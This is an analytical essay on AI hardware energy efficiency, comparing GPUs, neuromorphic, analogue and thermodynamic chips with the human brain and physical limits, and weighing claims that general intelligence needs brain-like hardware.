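The hardware lottery may have held back spiking networks. The unsuitable chip explains much of the fourfold gap in speed between Liu's spiking language model and GPT-2. It doesn't directly explain why the spiking model also predicted text less accurately, because the same network would make essentially the same predictions on a spiking chip. The lottery may have contributed indirectly to that gap in accuracy, since researchers have spent far more time and computation improving transformers.

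The case for a different chip is stronger for energy-based models, because they rely on long chains of sampling that GPUs do inefficiently. But slow mixing is partly due to the method itself. In the earlier example of two strongly linked p-bits, raising the weight from 5 to 8.5 would make them about 1,000 times less likely to leave a state in which they agree at each update, which would cancel the benefit of a chip 1,000 times as fast.

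Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The most convincing evidence would be an idea that beats transformers in slow simulations, for example by learning more from the same data, and keeps its lead as the models grow. Measurements would also have to show that the proposed chip performs the slow part efficiently. Somebody could then pay for one large, inefficient run on GPUs, much as Google did with its CPU cores. If the handicap is only fourfold, as in Liu's test, a large laboratory can easily afford that. Extropic's scaling results for Z1T are a step towards such evidence, but they don't show a lead over ordinary transformers.

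### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has considered a more radical way to save energy. Manufacturers normally make chips precise enough for the same program to run identically on all of them. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes giving up this uniformity and letting each cheap, low-power analogue device learn to use its own peculiarities. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because what a device has learned is lost when it fails.

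Copying the settings to another device doesn't work. Suppose training arrives at a setting of 0.5 on a device that produces weights 20% stronger than their settings, so the actual weight is 0.6. Another device might produce weights 20% weaker, so the same setting would give 0.4. Engineers could correct this by measuring every device, but mortal computation saves effort by not requiring those measurements. A new device would instead have to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

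Some analogue chips are not mortal in Hinton's sense. IBM's chips run weights trained elsewhere, and engineers try to make the devices reproduce those weights accurately. HKU's associative memory is closer to Hinton's idea, because its training compensates for the defects of one particular chip.

Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, consider this approach a crucial path to general AI, partly because it saves the energy used to move data to a processor. But Groq's chips and Taalas's HC1 save most of that energy without being mortal, and a manufacturer can make as many identical copies of them as it likes. Mortal computation therefore has to save enough beyond that, through cheaper manufacturing and lower-power analogue circuits, to make up for losing exact copies.

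Hinton came to doubt the analogue approach while trying to design low-power analogue language models at Google, according to an interview reproduced in *Geoffrey Hinton*. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each study different data and average their weight changes, so every copy learns from what the others have seen. With a trillion weights, each exchange involves around a trillion bits, while a sentence from one person to another carries a few hundred at most. Averaging doesn't work for "mortal" analogue devices, because the same setting has a different effect on each one.

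The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a trillion bits of weight changes don't contain a trillion bits of new knowledge. A model can also learn more from another model's outputs than from a sentence, for instance if those outputs include the probability of every possible next token. But exact copying is still far more efficient than teaching. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer all 5.6 TB of Kimi K3's weights in about seven and a half minutes.

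Hinton's other reason is that digital computers can use backpropagation, which "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". In a 2026 podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton said he had always believed that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, until he saw the advantage of sharing weights. A better learning method for analogue devices would weaken the second reason but not the first.

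### A chip that needs a thousandth of the energy

Suppose a laboratory receives a chip that matches its GPUs in price, speed and results on today's models, but the whole machine uses a thousandth of the energy.

The laboratory could run its models in new places. Verma measured 4.03 joules per token for a single request. At that rate, a phone battery holding 50,000 joules could power about 12,000 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B. With the new chip, it could power 12 million. That would be very useful in phones and robots, but the model would be no more capable than in a data centre.

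The effect on research would depend on whether money or electricity had limited the laboratory's computing. If money was the limit and electricity made up a tenth of its computing costs, the saving would pay for only about 11% more computing. If electricity was the limit, the laboratory could run up to 1,000 times as many chips on the same supply, provided it could buy them. It could then train much larger models and run many more experiments.

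A different chip could also let a model make more attempts at each problem. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. This works well for mathematical proofs and other answers that a computer can check. It works less well when checking an answer is as hard as finding it, and it doesn't help if the model has no chance of success.

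The quality of each answer would not change. GPT-5 would still score zero for storing long-term memories. A long chain of reasoning would take as much time as before, because the chip is no faster. The laboratory would have no new training data, and physical experiments would take just as long.

The chip could even make it harder for new ideas to compete. If it ran transformers on a thousandth of the energy but saved none on other kinds of model, those models would use 1,000 times more energy relative to transformers than they did before.

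## The human brain and the laws of physics as measures of what is possible

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700. People can already do everything general AI would have to do, so supporters of new chips often cite the brain as proof that far more efficient hardware is possible. The brain is under pressure to save energy. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025), it makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy.

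The brain proves that a 20-watt machine can have general intelligence. But its wattage doesn't show how much better it is than a GPU, because watts measure how fast something uses energy, not how much it gets done. The comparison gives different results for energy per word, energy per operation, memory and learning.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp starts with conversation, in which people speak about 200 words a minute. At 20 watts, the brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word. For language models, Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word and takes the energy use of 12 models from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025). On GPUs serving many requests at once, these models typically used less than 6 joules per word.

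Other measurements give very different results. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports 17.5 joules per token for a model on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, or 29.8 joules counting the whole computer. The table compares these figures with Verma's for Llama-3.1-8B, again assuming two tokens per word.

| | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person speaking 200 words a minute, brain only | 6 |
| The same person, whole body at 100 watts | 30 |
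| Person writing 10 words a minute, brain only | 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, 64 requests at once | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, one request | 8 |
| Model on Blackwell GPUs, GPU only | 35 |
| The same model, whole computer | 60 |

The 6-joule figure for speech is based on all the energy the brain uses, including what it uses to see, move and keep the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp includes these tasks because a person can't switch them off. The comparison also counts all words equally, although a small model's words may be worth much less than an expert's.

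Energy per solved problem is a fairer measure. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Among models that scored above 80%, the GPUs used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer. Contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and a brain uses 4 watt-hours in that time. Google's measurements, which Yang and Armour cite, put the total energy use, including the rest of the data centre, at about 1.7 times that of the accelerators. Even at that total, the most efficient models already use about as little energy per correct answer as a contestant who gets everything right.

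The choice of model matters as much as the choice of chip. On one GPU, a model from IBM's Granite family used 27 times as much energy as one from Google's Gemma family and got a slightly lower average score.

### Energy per operation

Neurons pass signals to one another at connections called synapses. If each spike that arrives at a synapse counts as one operation, Olin-Ammentorp's figures for the brain give:

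(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.7 spikes a second) ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule

Most of the 170 accelerators in Olin-Ammentorp's survey fall below this range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach the bottom of it. The B200 peaks at about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which equals about 4.5 trillion synaptic operations because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Olin-Ammentorp expects a digital multiplication could match a synaptic operation in energy use within about a decade on current trends.

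This comparison assumes that a synapse does nothing more than multiply. Real synapses release their chemicals at random, change strength over several timescales, and take part in learning. The brain also skips inactive connections, as spiking chips do. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objects that the two kinds of operation aren't comparable, because a chip's operations per second determine exactly how many sums it can do, but a number of synaptic operations doesn't correspond to any particular performance.

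The brain uses most of its energy for things other than computation. Levy and Calvert (2020) estimate in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* that long-distance communication in the cortex takes more than 20 times as much energy as computation, a ratio they later raised to 35. Computers have a similar problem moving data between memory and processors, known as the memory bottleneck.

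### Memory and learning

The brain has a much clearer lead in memory. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that each synapse can store about 4.7 bits in its size. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to 59 to 590 TB. The largest system in the survey holds 288 GB, so the brain stores at least 200 times as much. Kimi K3's weights take up 5.6 TB, about a tenth of the lower estimate.

The figure estimates how much information the brain could store, not how much knowledge it holds. Many synapses may store redundant information or help to control the body. But the figure also leaves out other properties of synapses that might store information.

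The brain also keeps all this memory where it uses it. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, calculated that reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory chips three centimetres from a GPU's arithmetic units would use about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the brain's power. A data centre could spread that energy across many inputs by batching them, but a single robot could not.

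To estimate the energy a person uses to learn, Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, since people learn by moving around and gathering information. Over 25 years, that comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights. Training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours, and each thousand is as much as about 45 people use in their first 25 years.

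The brain's advantage is that it needs less data, although it uses more energy per word. A person who hears or reads 200 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 880 million words in 25 years, using 90 joules per word. If the 10-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens, it would process about 570 times as many words for the same energy, at 0.16 joules each. The person also learns from sight, sound and touch, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so counting only words exaggerates the difference. A trained model, unlike a person, can also be copied.

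A chip that matched the brain's energy per operation would still need a better learning method to learn from as little data as a person does.

### How much computation the brain does

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates how many arithmetic operations a second would be enough for a computer to do everything the brain can. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods:

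| Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Count the spikes arriving at synapses and allow for the work of modelling them | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from networks that recognise images, as the visual cortex does | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from a simple model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Compare the brain's internal communication with a supercomputer's | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

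Carlsmith relies most on the first row, which spans four orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Two come from uncertainty about how many spikes arrive at synapses each second. The range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, based on 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. The other two come from uncertainty about how many operations each arriving spike requires. A simple model needs about one, but Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the neuron's response is more complicated. Learning might need more still, and one very detailed neural network model of a neuron suggests about 10²¹ operations a second for the whole brain.

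Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures describe a sufficient amount of computation, not the minimum, since a computer might do the same tasks more efficiently.

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that efficiency, the power needed to match the brain would be:

| Operations needed per second | Power on H100s | Compared with the brain's 20 watts |
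|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 W | About a third |
| 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 35 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 70,000 W | 3,500 times |

The uncertainty about the brain is so large that GPUs could already be more efficient than the brain or thousands of times less efficient.

The table also leaves out memory. The full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), gives the example of a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing its synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

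### Landauer's bound

Physics offers a measure of efficiency that doesn't depend on the brain. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure takes a bit that could be 0 or 1 and always leaves it at 0. Under the laws of physics, the difference between the two starting states can't vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat.

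Comparisons with this bound can be misleading if they count only the bits in a model's output, because the model has to do billions of operations to choose those bits. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) divides 1.8 joules, a typical energy per token, by the minimum energy needed to erase the dozen or so bits in one token, and concludes that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the limit. By Carlsmith's estimate, an ideal computer with today's multiplier designs could do about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. The 16 billion operations behind a token from Llama-3.1-8B would then take about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 60 million.

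A practical chip can't get close to Landauer's bound either, because its bits have to be reliable. Heat makes particles jostle at random, and a bit stored with an energy E flips by accident with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion ticks a second. If a tenth of them switch on each tick, the errors would be:

| Energy per bit | Multiple of Landauer's bound | Chance of error | Errors on the whole chip |
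|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 kT | 1 | 50% | 7 × 10¹⁸ a second |
| 20 kT | 29 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 30 billion a second |
| 40 kT | 58 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | About 60 a second |
| 60 kT | 87 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ | One every three months |

Switching quickly also uses more energy. An ordinary chip switches a wire by connecting it directly to a fixed voltage, which is fast but turns the stored energy into heat. Adiabatic or reversible computing would recover much of that energy by raising and lowering the voltage gradually, but it makes each step slower and needs very different circuits.

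### The room left in ordinary silicon

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far ordinary digital chips could improve. CMOS is the standard transistor technology in GPUs and almost all other processors. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

Energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

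None of the future values is known exactly, so Ho and colleagues give each a range. For one 4-bit operation, they assume 30 to 3,000 switches, each using 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the same number of wires. They assume an average wire length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

With the middle value of every range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so the chip does about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Drawing values at random from the ranges many times gives a lower typical result, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because one of the two often uses much more energy than the other.

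At 16-bit precision, the H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide their limit by 16 to get 2.9 × 10¹⁴, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

Newer chips are already closer to this limit. By their specifications for 16-bit numbers, it is about 130 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's B200 and 75 times that of Google's Ironwood TPU.

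The estimate is optimistic in that it mostly covers wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the longer distances data travels to and from separate memory. It also excludes analogue, in-memory, optical and reversible computing. Memristor and thermodynamic chips could therefore exceed this limit without breaking any law of physics, but the estimate doesn't show that they will.

### Is the brain close to its limits?

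If the brain is far less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving long after it matched the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has put the gap at about six orders of magnitude. *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) argues that the gap is only about one order of magnitude, and that GPUs are within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limits. If Cannell is right, matching the brain would use up most of the possible improvement.

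Cannell's argument has three steps:

1. A reliable bit needs far more energy than Landauer's bound.
2. A wire behaves like a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which has to pay that energy to pass on a bit. The brain's wiring would then need 0.1 to 1 watt.
3. A synapse multiplies with analogue signals, and 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. All the brain's synapses together would need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

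The total is within about a factor of ten of the roughly 10 watts that Cannell allows for the brain's computation. Cannell also explains the brain's slowness as a way to save energy. A brain-like machine that used 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 megawatts at a billion steps a second.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) makes the most basic objection. A reliable bit needs a lot of stored energy, but a machine can in principle recover all but kT ln 2 of it. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any energy. Computers also don't have to multiply with analogue signals, and DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital 8-bit multiplication could use less than 1/10,000 of the energy in Cannell's estimate. Cannell replied that the original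 claim was only about conventional, irreversible computers, the only kind engineers know how to build at scale.

The physicist Steven Byrnes disputes the second step even for ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023), he attributes the wasted energy to a mismatch of voltages. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a readable signal down a wire. Because energy rises with the square of the voltage, wires use roughly 500,000 times as much energy as they need to. Tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch could remove this waste. Byrnes thinks several designs are physically sound but doesn't expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

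A prize contest in 2023 drew more than 100 comments on the dispute. One contestant worked out that a particular coaxial cable would beat Cannell's minimum for wires. The organiser was initially sympathetic to Cannell but became "much more skeptical", though still persuaded by many of the points about design trade-offs.

The critics have the better argument about fundamental physics. Levy and Calvert also calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy, although they consider it efficient once communication is included. Cannell's estimate is more useful as a guide to conventional engineering, where it roughly agrees with the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

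The dispute affects how much new chips could improve. If Cannell is right, better versions of today's circuits can become 10 to 100 times more efficient at most, and analogue chips have their best chance at low precision. By Cannell's reasoning, each extra bit needs about four times as many charged particles, so a 4-bit multiplication would take about 1/256 of the energy of an 8-bit one. If Byrnes is right, wires could become far more efficient. But by Amdahl's law, if wires used half of a chip's energy, improving them alone could only double the chip's efficiency, and larger gains would require better transistors too.

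### How large a gain is physically possible

For a language model, the possible saving depends on how much of the energy now goes on anything except arithmetic. At the H100's peak efficiency, the arithmetic for one token from Llama-3.1-8B would take about 0.011 joules. Verma measured 0.091 joules with 64 requests at once and 4.03 with one. Combining these figures with the estimate by Ho and colleagues gives:

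| Improvement | 64 requests at once | One request |
|---|---|---|
| Use energy only for arithmetic, at the H100's peak efficiency | 8 times | 360 times |
| Bring the arithmetic to the estimated silicon limit | 207 times | 207 times |
| Both | About 1,700 times | About 74,000 times |

Physics therefore doesn't rule out a 1,000-fold gain for a whole system. For a robot or phone serving one user, much of that gain could come from keeping the weights in place, as the brain does. A busy data centre would need nearly all the improvement that ordinary silicon may allow, or a different kind of computing, to achieve the same gain.

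General AI also doesn't have to be as efficient as the brain. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* calculated that the world's power supply, which they put at 5 terawatts, could run 250 million such machines. At that efficiency, energy would limit how many machines people could run, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building the first one.

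## The claim that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware

Some researchers have argued that a machine can't be generally intelligent unless its hardware works like a brain. Others claim only that such hardware would make it practical to give machines the abilities they still lack. Researchers on neuromorphic projects have alternated between these two claims since at least 2008, sometimes within a single article.

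### SyNAPSE and the cat-scale simulation

In 2008 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started a programme called SyNAPSE to build neuromorphic electronics on the scale of a brain. *SyNAPSE* (Modha, 2008) reproduces the agency's description, which says that complex real-world environments demand "an intelligence that has not yet been captured in an algorithmic-computational paradigm". DARPA also said that ordinary computers were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in such environments. It attributed this partly to computers needing algorithms written by people, whereas brains learn the important features of their surroundings automatically.

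That reasoning confused how a machine's circuits work with whether people write its rules by hand. Neural networks running on GPUs, which are programmable machines, have since learned their own features from data.

Dharmendra Modha led IBM's team in the programme. In November 2009 the team and its partners announced a simulation with a billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) reports that the simulation ran on a conventional supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, or about 14 bytes per synapse.

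Henry Markram, a neuroscientist running a rival brain simulation in Lausanne, objected to IBM's simulation in an angry letter to the company's chief technology officer, which appears in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He wrote that the simulation treated each neuron as a single point, without branches or detailed ion channels, and that anyone with a big enough computer could have done the same. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha had been telling journalists it was a "cat-SCALE simulation" and not a cat brain.

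Both had a point, since running a network that size was a real feat of computing but didn't produce a cat's abilities. At the time, nobody had simulated even a fruit fly's reaction to drinking sugar water. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that the field had no basic theory of cognition, so nobody knew which details of the brain a model had to include. A neuromorphic chip could have run the same network with less energy, but researchers still wouldn't have known which details it needed. Markram's more detailed approach didn't solve this problem either. In 2009 he promised a simulated human brain within ten years, but there was still none by 2019.

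### MoNETA and the memristor

Versace and Chandler (2010) made the claim most directly in *The Brain of a New Machine*. At Boston University, they were designing MoNETA, a software model of a mammal's brain, to run on a memristor chip that HP was developing for SyNAPSE. They wrote that researchers had suspected for decades that "real artificial intelligence can't be done on traditional hardware".

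Two pages later they conceded that a true AI "could hypothetically run on conventional hardware", although it would be "fantastically inefficient" and need a large cluster of GPUs. This claim about efficiency is much easier to defend than the claim that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware.

They expected powerful brain-like systems on cheap, widely available hardware within five years, but that didn't happen. SyNAPSE's target was 10 billion memristor synapses per square centimetre, while TetraMem's MLX300, a commercial design from 2026, holds up to 64 million weights on the whole chip.

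They argued against conventional hardware by pointing to its record. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, weighed 1.4 tons. Ten years later, a chip the size of a thumbnail had the same processing power, but they thought AI was no closer. In DARPA's 2007 contest for driverless cars in a mock city, almost half the teams were eliminated within hours. Conventional hardware soon did better. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two GPUs, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which run on conventional chips, have since carried paying passengers in several American cities.

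Versace and Chandler proposed a clear test. A simulated animal would have to learn the Morris water maze, in which a rat uses visual cues to swim to a hidden platform. Nobody would program the behaviour or tell the animal in advance what is good or bad for it. They planned to simulate thousands of slightly different brains, keep the best, and only then put the winning design on a memristor chip. So even in this plan, conventional computers would do the search for intelligence, and the memristor chip would run the result efficiently.

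### TrueNorth

IBM's work on SyNAPSE led to TrueNorth, a spiking chip that Modha (2014) presented in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*. DARPA contributed $53.5 million, according to Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons*. Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* gives the programme's final goal as a machine the size of a shoebox.

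| | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth chip | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W |
| Planned rack of 4,096 chips | 4 billion | 1 trillion | about 4,000 W |
| The shoebox | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 1,000 W |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 20 W |

Providing the shoebox's synapses would have taken about 390,000 TrueNorth chips, which would draw 27 kilowatts, not counting the links between them. TrueNorth did 46 billion synaptic operations per joule, about 1/76 of Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the brain and about 1/100 of the peak efficiency of NVIDIA's much newer B200 with 4-bit numbers.

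Modha said, "we have not built the brain, or any brain here". TrueNorth couldn't learn as it ran, but Modha hoped to add that ability later.

Nothing TrueNorth could do required brain-like hardware, since a simulator running on conventional computers could do it too, using more energy. IBM wrote the simulator, called Compass, to check the chip's design, and it matched the chip spike for spike. Developers used it to build applications long before the first chips came back from the factory.

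IBM's project began as a search for a new kind of intelligence, but its next chip, NorthPole, dropped the spikes and runs ordinary neural networks. Modha said of the project, "We are driven not so much by neuroscience". In November 2025, 17 years after the project began, he described a system of 288 NorthPole cards that runs three copies of an 8-billion-weight language model on 30 kilowatts. Each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second, which is faster than an H100's memory would allow for a model of that size with two-byte weights. If each copy serves the stated 28 users, the system uses about 1 joule per token. That is roughly 11 times Verma's figure for an H100 with 64 requests, though Verma's figure leaves out the rest of the server.

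### From Tianjic to "thermodynamic general intelligence"

In 2019 a team led from Tsinghua University published a paper in *Nature* with "artificial general intelligence" in its title, describing a chip called Tianjic. The team's argument was more modest than the title. Some researchers approach general AI through computer science and others through neuroscience, and the team thought the two groups' incompatible chips were slowing progress. Tianjic could run neural networks from both approaches at once. It steered a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, obeyed spoken commands and avoided obstacles, and the chip typically drew about 0.4 watts.

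TechNode (2019) called the suggestion that the chip could lead to general AI "probably overblown". A year later, Zhang and colleagues reported that the bicycle's five networks behaved identically on a GPU. A shared low-power platform is convenient, especially on a bicycle, but researchers could already combine the two kinds of network on a GPU.

*Bridging Brains and Machines* (Shankar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes uniting neuroscience, general AI and neuromorphic computing in one research programme. The paper is mainly a survey and began as a university course project. It presents spikes and changeable synapses as design principles for future general AI. It also compares transformer attention and the pre-training of language models to processes in the brain. If that comparison holds, it counts against the need for brain-like hardware, because developers built those methods on GPUs and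 TPUs. Two of the survey's four open challenges, combining spikes with large models and learning throughout life without forgetting, are problems that a brain-like route to general AI would have to solve.

The newest version of this claim comes from Extropic, which announced in summer 2026 that "We are in the foothills of thermodynamic general intelligence". The company cites humans as proof that a better way to build intelligence can exist, using natural randomness and less data and power. But this doesn't show that randomness makes people intelligent, since brains also differ from GPUs in their wiring, way of learning and evolutionary history. In the same announcement, Extropic credits today's models with "Fields Medal-level mathematical intelligence", which weakens the case that general intelligence needs a different kind of chip.

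### The necessity argument

None of these projects set out the strong claim as a full argument. It would need to go roughly like this:

1. General intelligence requires a certain ability.
2. That ability depends on spikes, on local learning, or on a physical process such as electrical noise.
3. Digital chips don't have these things.
4. Therefore no digital chip can be generally intelligent.

The third premise fails on its most natural reading, because a digital chip can calculate all of these processes, as Compass did for TrueNorth. A simulated neuron can send the same signal as a physical one, and the signal is what matters here. If TrueNorth and Compass sent the same spikes to a robot's motors, the robot would move in the same way. A supporter could object that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. That objection may have more force in debates about consciousness than in debates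 about general capability, which is about what a system can do.

A supporter can still defend the premise by saying that digital chips can't do these things cheaply or quickly enough. The conclusion then has to change from "impossible" to "too expensive", as it did for Versace and Chandler.

The second premise depends on which ability the supporter means. Versace and Chandler named intuition, pattern recognition, improvisation and coping with ambiguity, and thought that the processors and software of 2010 were dreadful at all of them. Models on conventional chips have improved a lot since then.

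In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. Both proofs, described in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), have computer-checked versions. That September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

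METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours. The tasks are mostly software work, and those used for the 27-hour figure have checkable answers.

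ARC-AGI-3 is the test most like the water maze. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

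OpenAI and Anthropic run their models mainly on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, so these abilities evidently don't need spikes, memristors or thermal noise. Some other ability might, but a supporter of the claim would have to name it and explain why conventional chips can't support it. That models can't do something yet is poor evidence, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to at least 70% in eight months.

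### The practicality argument

The weaker argument is harder to dismiss:

1. General AI still lacks abilities such as learning continually, controlling a body in real time and learning from little data.
2. These are missing because they take too much time or energy on today's chips.
3. Brain-like chips would make them practical.

Models do still lag in some of these areas, so most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Researchers can test it by giving a conventional system far more hardware and electricity than would be practical in a product. If the gap remains, the cause is probably the algorithm or the data.

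AI models seem to fail at **office work** for reasons that have little to do with chips. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A cheaper chip would let a model write a hundred drafts, but that helps little if the model can't recognise the best one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Neither model needed a neuromorphic chip, so differences in training are a more likely explanation for the gap. Good training data may also be scarce, because research reports are much harder to grade automatically than proofs.

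**Visual perception** looks similar. Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer, which uses more computation, helped far less with visual questions than with text. This suggests that the weakness comes from how models learn to see rather than from too little computation. The test isn't decisive, because extra reasoning can't recover a detail that the model lost when it first processed the image, and a cheaper chip might let it process images more finely.

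The chip matters more in robotics. Extropic says that robots can't carry nearly enough computing power to be capable on their own. In the Loihi 2 tests, the Jetson, a GPU board meant for robots, took about 70 milliseconds to produce one token from a small language model. A hand moving at a metre a second travels 7 centimetres in that time. In the time the 24 Loihi 2 chips took, it would travel 2.4 centimetres. Engineers can partly avoid the delay by letting a large model plan while a small, fast network controls the movements.

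However, a laboratory can connect a robot to a rack of GPUs by cable, which removes most of the limits on power and weight. Robots connected this way are still not as good with their hands as people are, so the onboard chip is not the main obstacle. One likely reason is a lack of data. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but there is no comparable record of what it feels like to fold a shirt or loosen a stuck lid. Once developers have given a robot the skill, a better chip could make it cheaper and more independent.

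**Learning after deployment** is probably the strongest argument for new hardware. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain can use new information immediately, while an AI model learns in a separate training phase. But current chips can already do the arithmetic for immediate updates quickly enough. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as inference, so one update of Llama-3.1-8B on a 1,000-token document takes about 48 trillion operations, or a twentieth of a second at an H100's peak speed.

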